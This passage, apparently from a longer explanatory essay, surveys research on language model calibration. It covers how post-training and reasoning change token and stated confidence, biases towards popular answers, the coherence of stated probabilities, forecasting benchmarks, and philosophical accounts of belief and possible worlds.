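| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, reasoning first | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

A model can have an error of 0.95 only if it is almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. The post-trained Qwen3 models normally reason before answering, so asking them for only the answer probably removed most of their accuracy without lowering their confidence. When they did reason, they were better calibrated than the base models that reasoned, but worse than the base models that answered immediately.

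To see which part of post-training matters, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version fine-tuned on example responses, still with a cross-entropy loss, was better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between pairs of responses, using direct preference optimization. That method is not strictly reinforcement learning, but it also replaces the cross-entropy loss on which the explanation depends. Rewarding right answers can push a model's confidence towards 100 percent while its accuracy stays at 60 percent, as in the earlier example of the biased coin.

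Reasoning tended to make base models underconfident instead. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often led by a small margin. If 30 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the confidence is 60 percent, even though the most common answer is right nearly every time.

The theory covers only questions like those in the training text. It applies to each kind of question separately if the model can tell the kinds apart, because the model could then lower its loss by adjusting its confidence for each kind. In the table of invented numbers, a model that recognised obscure subjects could lower its loss by being less confident about them. But the theory gives the least assurance about questions that hardly ever occur in training, because adjusting confidence on them would lower the loss very little.

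### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues tested whether these results hold for more demanding questions. They first measured the probabilities that up to twenty models gave to single answer labels. Many of the post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one label whether or not it was right. The researchers call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. Rescaling can correct confidence that is consistently too high, but it can't show which answers are doubtful when confidence is almost the same for every question.

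Calibration among reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities were as polarized as those of other post-trained models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the companies have not disclosed enough to check.

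The main experiment covered 685,000 long answers from twelve post-trained models. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science questions. When asked for the probability that their answer was correct, the models mostly gave one of a few high numbers. When asked to classify the answer as true or false, many gave "true" a probability near 1. Another method multiplied the confidence scores of all the tokens, which gives a number close to zero for any long answer, whatever its quality.

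In Müller and colleagues' tests, only agreement among ten sampled answers gave well-calibrated results. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning breaks semantic calibration, but they scored only the most common answer to each question. Müller and colleagues scored every answer by the share of the ten that agreed with it, so if seven say "yes" and three say "no", the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. For multiple-choice questions, they also asked about each option separately. Answers that reach different wrong conclusions then count as agreeing if they all reject that option, which removes the scatter that made Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning models look underconfident.

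Their main comparison of methods also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even when confidence is consistently too low. For example, accuracies of 60, 80 and 100 percent at confidence levels of 40, 60 and 80 percent give a correlation of 1 but a calibration error of 0.2. Müller and colleagues also publish calibration plots, which they describe as well aligned. Read cautiously, both studies suggest that agreement still helps to identify doubtful answers after reasoning, but the agreement score may not equal the chance of being right.

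### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that reasons has at least two kinds of confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the chance that a model will solve a problem, estimated before it starts, from the chance that the answer it reached is right. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the correct estimate beforehand is 60 percent. After an attempt, the right estimate for its answer may be 95 percent if the attempt ended with a successful check, or close to zero if it ended in a contradiction. In *CALIBER*, training each estimate towards its own target improved calibration without a substantial loss of performance.

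*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the best time to measure a model's confidence depends on how the model was trained. On mathematics problems, confidence after reinforcement learning became informative only once the model had committed to a line of solution. Reinforcement learning can therefore damage one measure of confidence while leaving another useful. Taking this timing into account when combining several solutions raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over a simple majority vote. In on-policy distillation, a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own attempts. The confidence of models trained this way was useful early on, but later in a solution higher confidence could go with more errors.

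Engineers can also change the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes the usual right-or-wrong reward as known to worsen calibration and increase hallucination. Its alternative adds a reward when right answers to the same question agree and when wrong ones disagree, which discourages a model from settling on a single wrong answer. This lowered the calibration error and raised the AUROC of confidence measured by semantic entropy.

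### Confidence in words

Many companies don't release token probabilities, so users often have only a model's stated confidence. How informative this is varies greatly with the questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, although the models made only nine and eight errors. Agreement with three further answers separated them less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning shifted the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to move 4 to 9 percent of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

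*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four model families, stated confidence was usually higher for plausible fabrications than for correct answers. The area under the curve was between 0.28 and 0.36.

In a test of newer models, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether an answer was right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenager's answer and had them state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 and rarely moved far from that. The six models' averages ranged from 62 to 88, so a stated confidence was a better indication of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.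 The task is narrow, and guessing an author's age may depend on cues that the models had little chance to learn to weigh.

Some of these failures may occur because models imitate how people write about being sure. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) compared how much a model's stated confidence was influenced by training passages related to the question and by passages that express confidence. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was sometimes influenced by passages that contained words like "confidence" but were unrelated to the question.

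### Does repetition create confidence?

How often a claim appears in text is some evidence that it is true, but copies and retold errors also raise the count. Looking only at a model's wrong answers can show whether its confidence rises with how often a claim is repeated, even when the claim is false.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares models' confidence in their answers with how often Wikipedia links those answers to the subject of the question. It uses about 26,000 questions on film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens, and repetition is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. Among wrong answers, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs and from 0.18 to 0.50 for films, depending on the model, after controlling for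 how well known the subject and the answer were. Because all of these answers are wrong, the correlations can't be explained by true answers being both more common and better supported.

For birthplaces the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear together. The evidence that wrong answers are more famous than right ones is also mixed. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, it tended to name a better-known city than the true one, but the directors it wrongly named for films were typically much less well known than the real ones. Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training text, and a wrong answer that often appears beside a film, such as its producer, may also be a more reasonable guess.

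Ni and colleagues then used the popularity measures to correct the models' confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. The correction worked because right answers were usually even more strongly associated with the question than wrong ones, so the counts contained information about reliability that the models' probabilities had not fully captured.

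In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer the same but changed how famous the wrong options were. Across 22 models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models chose an obscure or a famous option, while accuracy fell from 45 percent for obscure choices to 3 percent for famous ones.

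Much of that fall comes from the test's design. Few of the right answers are very famous, and in one version every wrong option is more famous than the right one, so picking the most famous option is always wrong. Here again, calibration depends on the questions, since changing the wrong options can change it even when the model stays the same.

Comparing accuracy is fairer and shows a smaller effect. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 44.9 percent right when all the wrong options were less famous than the right one, and 45.5 percent when they were all more famous. Between the same two conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67.3 to 58.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64.6 to 55.4 percent. Fame therefore led to some wrong choices, at least in these two commercial models, but the researchers could not measure the models' confidence without token probabilities.

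### When the same error is everywhere

Training a model from scratch gives the best control over repetition in its training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced them all, much as a shared misconception would.

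If a model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions simply reproduced their frequencies, it would give the right solution 50 percent of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59 percent when the wrong solutions contained random errors. It gave the right solution 48.8 percent when the wrong solutions followed the consistent false rule, or 49.3 percent when the solutions were equally long, so the right solution had no advantage. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and this rose to 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent of the solutions followed the rule.

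The problems were artificial, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The result also has exceptions. For one false rule that corrupted only a single step of each calculation, the models did shift some probability to the correct answer. In general, the models were better at filtering out errors that were inconsistent with one another than errors that were consistent.

A model can repeat common misconceptions with confidence and still be calibrated on a broader set of questions. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 80 percent on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 800. On a test built from the 200 it got wrong, its confidence would still be 80 percent, but its accuracy would be zero. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a similar mismatch on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, because it does not resemble the ordinary questions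 to which their theory applies.

Sampling more answers doesn't solve this problem. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, one model made nine errors and the other made eight. All the additional answers matched the original wrong answer in four of the first model's errors and two of the second's. Disagreement among samples can show that a model has no settled answer, but if the training text repeats a mistake, the samples are likely to repeat it too.

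## Can a model's probabilities be used as the probabilities of events?

Most calibration tests use questions whose answers are already known. People also ask language models about things nobody knows yet, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, and want a probability they can act on. Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities are the wrong source for one. They explain why with the example of a biased coin, where three different numbers could each be called "the probability of heads".

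### Three numbers for one coin

As before, the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The 70 percent in the table is invented.

| Target | What it measures | Value for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | How often people write "heads" at this point | 70% |
| Answering well | The guess that is right most often | 100% |
| Describing the event | The chance that the coin lands heads | 60% |

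Pretraining, or distribution estimation, trains a model to give the 70 percent. Training for correct answers, which Wagner and Abend call response prediction, trains it to give the 100 percent. A user who asks about the coin's bias wants the 60 percent. A model could estimate that from text, but only with information about how reports relate to events, such as the reporting rates in the banana example. Probabilities for coins also need correcting. In an experiment that Wagner and Abend cite, models generally favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

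A small change to the prompt can change the probabilities a model should give. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" a probability of about its share of the words that follow that phrase in the training text. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best reply is always the most common next word, so its probability should be close to 1. On Wagner and Abend's account, a perfect model would therefore give different probabilities in the two cases, although an earlier study had assumed they would be the same.

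### When a text probability equals an event probability

Wagner and Abend treat a text as the work of a writer who has beliefs about an event and a goal in writing about it. The probability of "heads" is then a sum over the goals that the writer might have:

P("heads" | prompt) = Σ P(goal | prompt) × P(a writer with this goal writes "heads")

Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. If the prompt makes clear that the writer watched the toss and always reports the result, the probability that the writer puts "heads" is also 60 percent. If the writer has to predict the result, the two probabilities are guaranteed to match when the writer's estimate equals the true chance (correct belief) and the writer chooses words at random in proportion to that estimate (faithful reporting). Faithful reporting would require someone who gives heads a 60 percent chance to write "tails" 40 percent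 of the time.

Few people make predictions like that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every writer correctly believes that heads has a 60 percent chance, but 80 percent of them name the more likely side and only 20 percent choose each side in proportion to its chance. The text probability of "heads" is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. If the writers instead believe that heads has a 45 percent chance, the 80 percent write "tails", and the text probability of "heads" drops to 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. An error of 15 percentage points in belief therefore lowers the text probability by 83 points.

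A population's beliefs can also be wrong. In another of Wagner and Abend's examples, based on a survey of American adults, 10 percent of the answers to a question about the Earth's shape are "flat". A model that gave this answer a 10 percent probability would describe public opinion accurately, but 10 percent is far too high as an estimate of the chance that the Earth is flat. Sampling from such a model also hides the disagreement, because one user in ten would read a confident statement that the Earth is flat, with no mention of the other view.

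### Is overconfidence a category error?

Researchers often compare the probability an assistant gives its answers with how often such answers are right, and conclude that the assistant is overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a category error. Suppose someone asks a model when the economist Mark Bils was born, and its best estimate, 22 March 1958, has a 60 percent chance of being right. A model that aims for accuracy should give this date every time, so it would be correct for the date's text probability to be close to 1. Wagner and Abend extend the criticism to Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which assumes that calibration is a sensible aim for a model that generates text.

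Token probabilities can still contain usable information about confidence. When base models answer immediately, the share of sampled answers with a given meaning usually matches the chance that this answer is right. Wagner and Abend's framework suggests a reason. People who write down the answer to a trivia question mostly know it, like the writer who watched the toss. A base model that is unsure of the answer therefore gets the lowest loss by dividing its probability among the candidates according to how likely each is to be correct.

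This reason doesn't apply to future events, because the people who wrote predictions were guessing too. A prompt could imitate a news report written after the event, but newspapers select what they report, so the model's probabilities would again be affected by reporting bias.

Some of the information also remains after post-training. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Agreement among the answers separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for the model's stated confidence and 0.596 for the probability it gave the token "true" when checking its own answer. If training had moved all the probability to the best guess, the 16 answers would always have agreed, and agreement could not have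 separated right answers from wrong ones. But agreement was not well calibrated. Its root-mean-square calibration error was 0.251, compared with 0.778 for stated confidence.

It is a "category error" to conclude that an assistant's answer has a 90 percent chance of being right because its text has a probability of 0.9. But the term is too strong if it means that sampling can't help people find doubtful answers.

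Matta and colleagues also tested whether the agreement scores could come from any single set of probabilities. They used two-step questions such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" A model that can answer this should be at least as confident about "Where was Steven Spielberg born?", since the harder step is done. On 31 percent of questions, agreement was lower for the easier version. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate of agreement, but Matta and colleagues describe the drops as often substantial.

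### Asking for the probability

Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write the probability in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. When asked about the coin, the model should answer "60 percent". Training for accuracy then does not reward exaggeration, because the accurate answer is the probability itself.

Training also needs a way to score such answers when nobody knows the true chance. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the coin, the expected score of stating q is

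0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

This is 0.25 at q = 0.5, 0.24 at q = 0.6 and 0.40 at q = 1. Lower is better, so the honest answer, q = 0.6, gets the best score. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. A reward for correct guesses lacks it and favours certainty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used proper scoring rules to train a model on 7,076 questions built from news events. With the Brier score as the reward, the model scored 0.165 on 965 new questions. The events happened in 28.5 percent of these, so answering 28.5 percent every time would have scored 0.204.

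Without such training, stated probabilities can be very poor. Matta and colleagues prompted their model for its confidence in each answer it had given to a question. Different answers to the same question exclude one another, so the figures should sum to one. On average the sum was off by 5.1, because the model gave several incompatible answers probabilities close to one. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, and that a model can't list probabilities for every possible version of a long text such as a story. They think ordinary post-training can fix the calibration. Removing a preference for "heads" from token probabilities would instead require different training text or a different loss.

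### Do the stated probabilities fit together?

Checking a forecast's accuracy normally means waiting for the outcome, but its coherence, or agreement with the rules of probability, can be checked immediately. The simplest test is whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this test on 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For most items, the possible labels are that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They took Qwen3.8-27B's answers both from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and from the probabilities it wrote out. They also tested Jev, a model the company TypeSafe trained to return probabilities instead of text.

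| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |

Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which leaves almost half the probability unaccounted for. This is good evidence for preferring stated probabilities, since the model and the questions are the same for both methods, but it comes from one model with its reasoning switched off. Jev's better result also weakens when a question has more than two answers, because its probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

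Reasoning models do better on the simple test of whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states in the 2020 election, and these sums were almost exactly one. GPT-5 sometimes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy, but it never rated them together as more likely than each of them alone.

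Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave newer models a harder test, in which they had to infer something the prompt did not state. In some items a news source reports a claim, and the model sees how often the source has been right before. The chance that the claim is true should equal

P(careful) × P(true | careful) + P(careless) × P(true | careless)

where "careful" and "careless" describe the source. With invented numbers, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so a model that gives these four values and then states 0.70 for the claim contradicts itself. Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

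The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst of the seven models, with a gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50 percent. More reasoning did not explain the differences. The two best models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and was less coherent than either on average. In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors against the known true probability. This is partly automatic, since two correct answers can't disagree, but it means a user can find some unreliable answers without knowing the truth.

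A gambler could profit from such contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. In one case GPT-OSS-120B gave 40 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise and 81.67 percent to either of the two. If these were the prices in cents of bets that pay a dollar, someone could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents, sell the combined one for 81.67 cents and earn 3.3 cents whatever the stock did, because the payouts cancel. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

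The guaranteed profit per dollar staked averaged 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts less coherent, in the worst cases by a factor of ten. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt removed almost all the incoherence. The model could therefore produce consistent probabilities, but it did not do so when asked about the events separately. Averaging repeated answers barely helped, because 95 percent of them were identical across five attempts.

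Coherence alone is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they give more extreme answers. A model that gives an event a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0 is coherent on that pair because the two sum to 1, even if the event doesn't happen.

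### Base rates

A good forecast usually starts from a base rate, how often something happens in general. Reporting bias should make base rates hard to learn from text. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) tested a related skill with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. One of their data sets records the first word people think of when they see another word. After "shove", 94 percent of people say "push", but "push" makes up only 0.05 percent of responses to all words. The models had to estimate both kinds of percentage, and the researchers combined the estimates into a measure of how strongly each pair of words is connected.

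With Claude's own estimates, the combined measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values. Replacing only Claude's base rates with the real ones raised the correlation to 0.88. The same change raised it from 0.57 to 0.65 for emotions in Reddit comments, but made no difference in a third data set, which had only three labels. So the base rates were the main obstacle on two of the three data sets.

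These are base rates of what people say, and Claude had seen only a few examples from the data set. The results don't show whether models have the same trouble with base rates of accidents or illnesses. In the same study, the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did almost as well as Claude's stated probabilities at estimating how often people give a particular response to a particular word (a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.45 for Claude). That fits the coin example, because token probabilities are supposed to estimate what people say next.

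### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting compares a model's stated probabilities with what happens, so it tests both what the model knows and how it turns that knowledge into a number. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from the betting site Polymarket, without web search or any other information. On about 1,500 of the more recent questions, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Answering every question with the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters did no better than this fixed answer, and the version with 7 billion did worse.

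The Claude models' probabilities were therefore only slightly informative about individual events. Newer versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The questions were settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, and only Opus 4.1 has a training cut-off safely before that date. The other three models' training data may include some of the outcomes, which makes their modest results even less impressive.

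Systems that can look things up do much better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an "AI superforecaster" is usually a leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The main public comparison is ForecastBench, which uses questions that nobody can answer yet, so no model can have memorised the outcomes. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of economic figures, conflicts and similar records. ForecastBench compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

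*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. The institute then expected AI to catch up around November 2026. By July 2026 it had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The difference between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

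Two objections make parity less certain. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems and the people answered different questions, and comparing them requires a statistical adjustment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looks at the market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 scored worse than the price they had received. None reliably beat it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. On these questions, a system could score well by copying a probability that human traders had worked out.

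People still did better in other comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were ahead of individual bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. It also cautions against trusting claims based on old questions, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

Despite these doubts, the best systems' stated probabilities are clearly useful estimates of how likely events are, at least for the kinds of questions that markets and databases cover. The tests didn't score stated and token probabilities from the same model, so they don't show that token probabilities would have failed.

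### Rare events

These results provide little evidence about chances such as one in a thousand. Potash left out items with probabilities below 10 or above 90 percent, because coherence there would be too easy. The Brier score is also not very sensitive to errors about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, stating 1 percent is wrong by a factor of ten but raises the expected score by only 0.00008. Stating 50 percent for the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time raises it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. A logarithmic score is more sensitive, and penalizes the tenfold error about a third as much as the error about the coin.

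Stated probabilities are also often too coarse. In the tests of events and their negations, Jev's answers to yes-or-no questions never went below 1 percent, so it could not have expressed a chance of one in 10,000. Qwen's stated probabilities, rounded to whole percentages, took only eight different values, and 70 percent of its answers were either 5 or 95 percent. Token probabilities can be far smaller, but they also depend on wording and topic, and they can never be exactly zero. A model can state a probability of zero for an impossible event.

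Checking such estimates takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 events, about one should happen if the true chance of each is 0.1 percent and about ten if it is 1 percent, so it takes hundreds of similar cases to tell the two chances apart.

### Are any of these numbers beliefs?

When a person gives rain a 60 percent chance, the number expresses how strongly they believe it will rain. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out an argument that nothing in a base model can be a belief. They grant for the sake of argument that the model's internal states represent the world. But carrying information isn't enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about animals even though the snow believes nothing.

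The argument depends on what counts as a defect. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by not being one. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that they help predict text, so a state is defective only if it makes those predictions worse. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, it would not be defective. On this view, a base model that gives "heads" a probability of 70 percent because writers choose it that often has made no error, regardless of how often the coin actually lands heads.

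Hofweber and colleagues think the argument has force against models trained only on text, but not against all language models. When human raters reward truthful answers during post-training, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states, which can then become beliefs. Carefully selecting the training text might have a similar effect.

A weakness of this reply is that raters can reward only what seems true to them. Proper scoring rules avoid that problem because the reward depends on what happened. If a training target can turn a state into a belief, a model trained on the outcomes of thousands of forecasts is a better candidate for having beliefs than one trained on raters' approval.

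The training target also may not settle whether a model's probabilities can be used as the probabilities of events. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce. A comforting falsehood may sometimes do that, but it is still a defective belief.

Even if some models have beliefs, it is unclear which number measures their strength. Hofweber and colleagues propose an account based on next-token probabilities. Wagner and Abend's argument is a problem for this account, because the post-training that might give a model beliefs also shifts probability towards the model's best guess. A model could then answer "heads" with a probability near 1 while the rest of its behaviour, including the probability it states, fits 60 percent confidence in heads.

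Incoherent probabilities don't settle whether a model has beliefs either. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect underlying beliefs. Matta and colleagues note that a contradiction may come from the model or from the method of measuring its confidence. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, and they are still taken to have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply. A model whose probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 0.53 could be irrational like the person or, like the toaster, not subject to those standards.

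## Can a model's output be read as a description of a possible world?

Suppose a base model continues the text "The expedition reached the summit and". In one continuation the climbers plant a flag, and in another they find an empty cabin. Each might describe a way things could have gone, though neither reports a real event that it could be checked against. A thousand continuations might then be a sample of these possibilities. On this reading, a model could be informative about what is possible even where its text probabilities are poor estimates of what is likely.

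### Worlds and descriptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces possible worlds by starting with a small situation and widening it. A woman is working at her desk, which is in a house, which is in a city, and so on until the situation includes everything, which is the actual world. Things could have gone differently. For example, a species that survived might have died out. Each complete way things could have gone is another possible world. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one world, and necessary if it is true in all of them.

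Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis defended the most literal answer, that other worlds are as real as ours and have their own stars and donkeys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* calls this view concrete modal realism. A rival approach makes worlds out of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* explains how a maximally consistent set of statements can define a world. Such a set contains no contradiction, and for every statement it contains either that statement or its negation.

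The second approach deals in sentences, as language models do, but a world settles every question, while a model's finite output leaves some open. If a story leaves just 100 independent yes-or-no questions open, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to answer them. A text therefore corresponds to the set of worlds in which all its sentences are true. Each further sentence shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. If two sentences contradict each other, the set is empty and the text describes no possible world.

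### What a story leaves unsaid

Readers favor some of the worlds that fit a story over others. They assume that Sherlock Holmes has a spleen, for example, without any story having to mention it. To explain this, Lewis (1978) proposed in *Truth in fiction* that something is true in a story if, among the worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact, it holds in those that differ least from ours. A world where Holmes has no spleen differs from ours more than the story requires, so the rule excludes it. A second version of the rule compares the worlds with the beliefs of the community where the story originated. If that community thought the Sun circled the Earth, then the Sun circles the Earth in the story.

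Lewis's rule supplies the obvious facts that writers leave out, but sampling from a model doesn't. Hardly any continuation of a Holmes story would mention his spleen, and those that did would probably mention it because something had happened to it. So counting how many continuations include a fact doesn't show whether it is true in the story.

It also matters who is telling the story. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. The singer is pretending to be a stockman who tells lies, so the boasts are false in the story. A base model's training text comes from liars, jokers and people with mistaken beliefs as well as from careful reporters. It is therefore safer to read its output as something somebody might write in some possible world than as something true there. Even a contradictory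 text fits this weaker reading, because people contradict themselves.

Conan Doyle contradicted himself when he gave Watson a shoulder wound in one place and a leg wound in another. Lewis deals with such stories by dividing them into consistent parts. He first counted as true only what holds in every part, but later preferred to count whatever holds in at least one. Under the later method, it is true in the stories that Watson has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both. A reader could treat a model's long and slightly inconsistent story the same way, as several descriptions of different worlds.

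### Does a coherent description show that something is possible?

Lewis thinks a story can sometimes prove that something is possible. He finds it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, but writes that if there could be, "a story could prove it". The story would have to be more detailed than philosophers' examples usually are. He also warns that a reader who accepts everything that holds in some part of an inconsistent story may wrongly conclude that something is possible. This warning applies well to generated text.

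Other philosophers have tried to say when being able to describe something shows that it is possible. Stephen Yablo argued in the 1990s that conceiving of something requires imagining a situation in which it appears to be true, not just failing to notice a contradiction. David Chalmers later distinguished what seems coherent at first from what would still seem coherent after ideal reasoning. He argues that only the second, with further qualifications, guarantees possibility.

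A story can seem coherent and still describe something impossible. Before July 2026, a story in which a mathematician proves the Jacobian conjecture would have seemed coherent even to experts. But no possible world contains a valid proof, because the conjecture is false, and a false mathematical statement is false in every world. A text containing Alpöge's counterexample does establish that a counterexample exists, and is therefore possible, but only because anyone can calculate the determinant and check the three points. The text's fluency doesn't establish this, since the story about a proof could be equally fluent.

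An event that is impossible under our laws of nature can be possible under others. A story about chilling a drink with fire may describe a world with such laws. So even a fully consistent story can't show that an event is improbable rather than impossible in our world.

### Text probability as an average over worlds

A more formal approach starts from the people who write the training text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat each speaker as writing from a world w, which contains everything that speaker believes. A model never observes w. It sees only the texts, so the distribution it learns is an average:

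P(text) = Σ P(w) × P(text | w)

Here P(w) is the chance that a speaker who contributes to the training text has the beliefs w. In one example, the text is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." Its sum includes a term for a legendary Viking hero and a term for someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit, and the Viking is much more likely to say this.

They ask whether these averages reveal entailment, the relation that holds between two sentences when the second is true in every world where the first is. In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe, with stopping as one more option. Merrill and colleagues prove that x entails y exactly when

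P(x y) = P(x x)

so that after saying x, a speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x. A small case with invented shares shows how this works. "John has a cat" here means at least one.

| World | Share of speakers | What a speaker there can do next | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cats | 50% | say "John has no cats", or stop | 1/2 |
| One cat | 30% | say "John has a cat", or stop | 1/2 |
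| Two cats | 20% | say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats", or stop | 1/3 |

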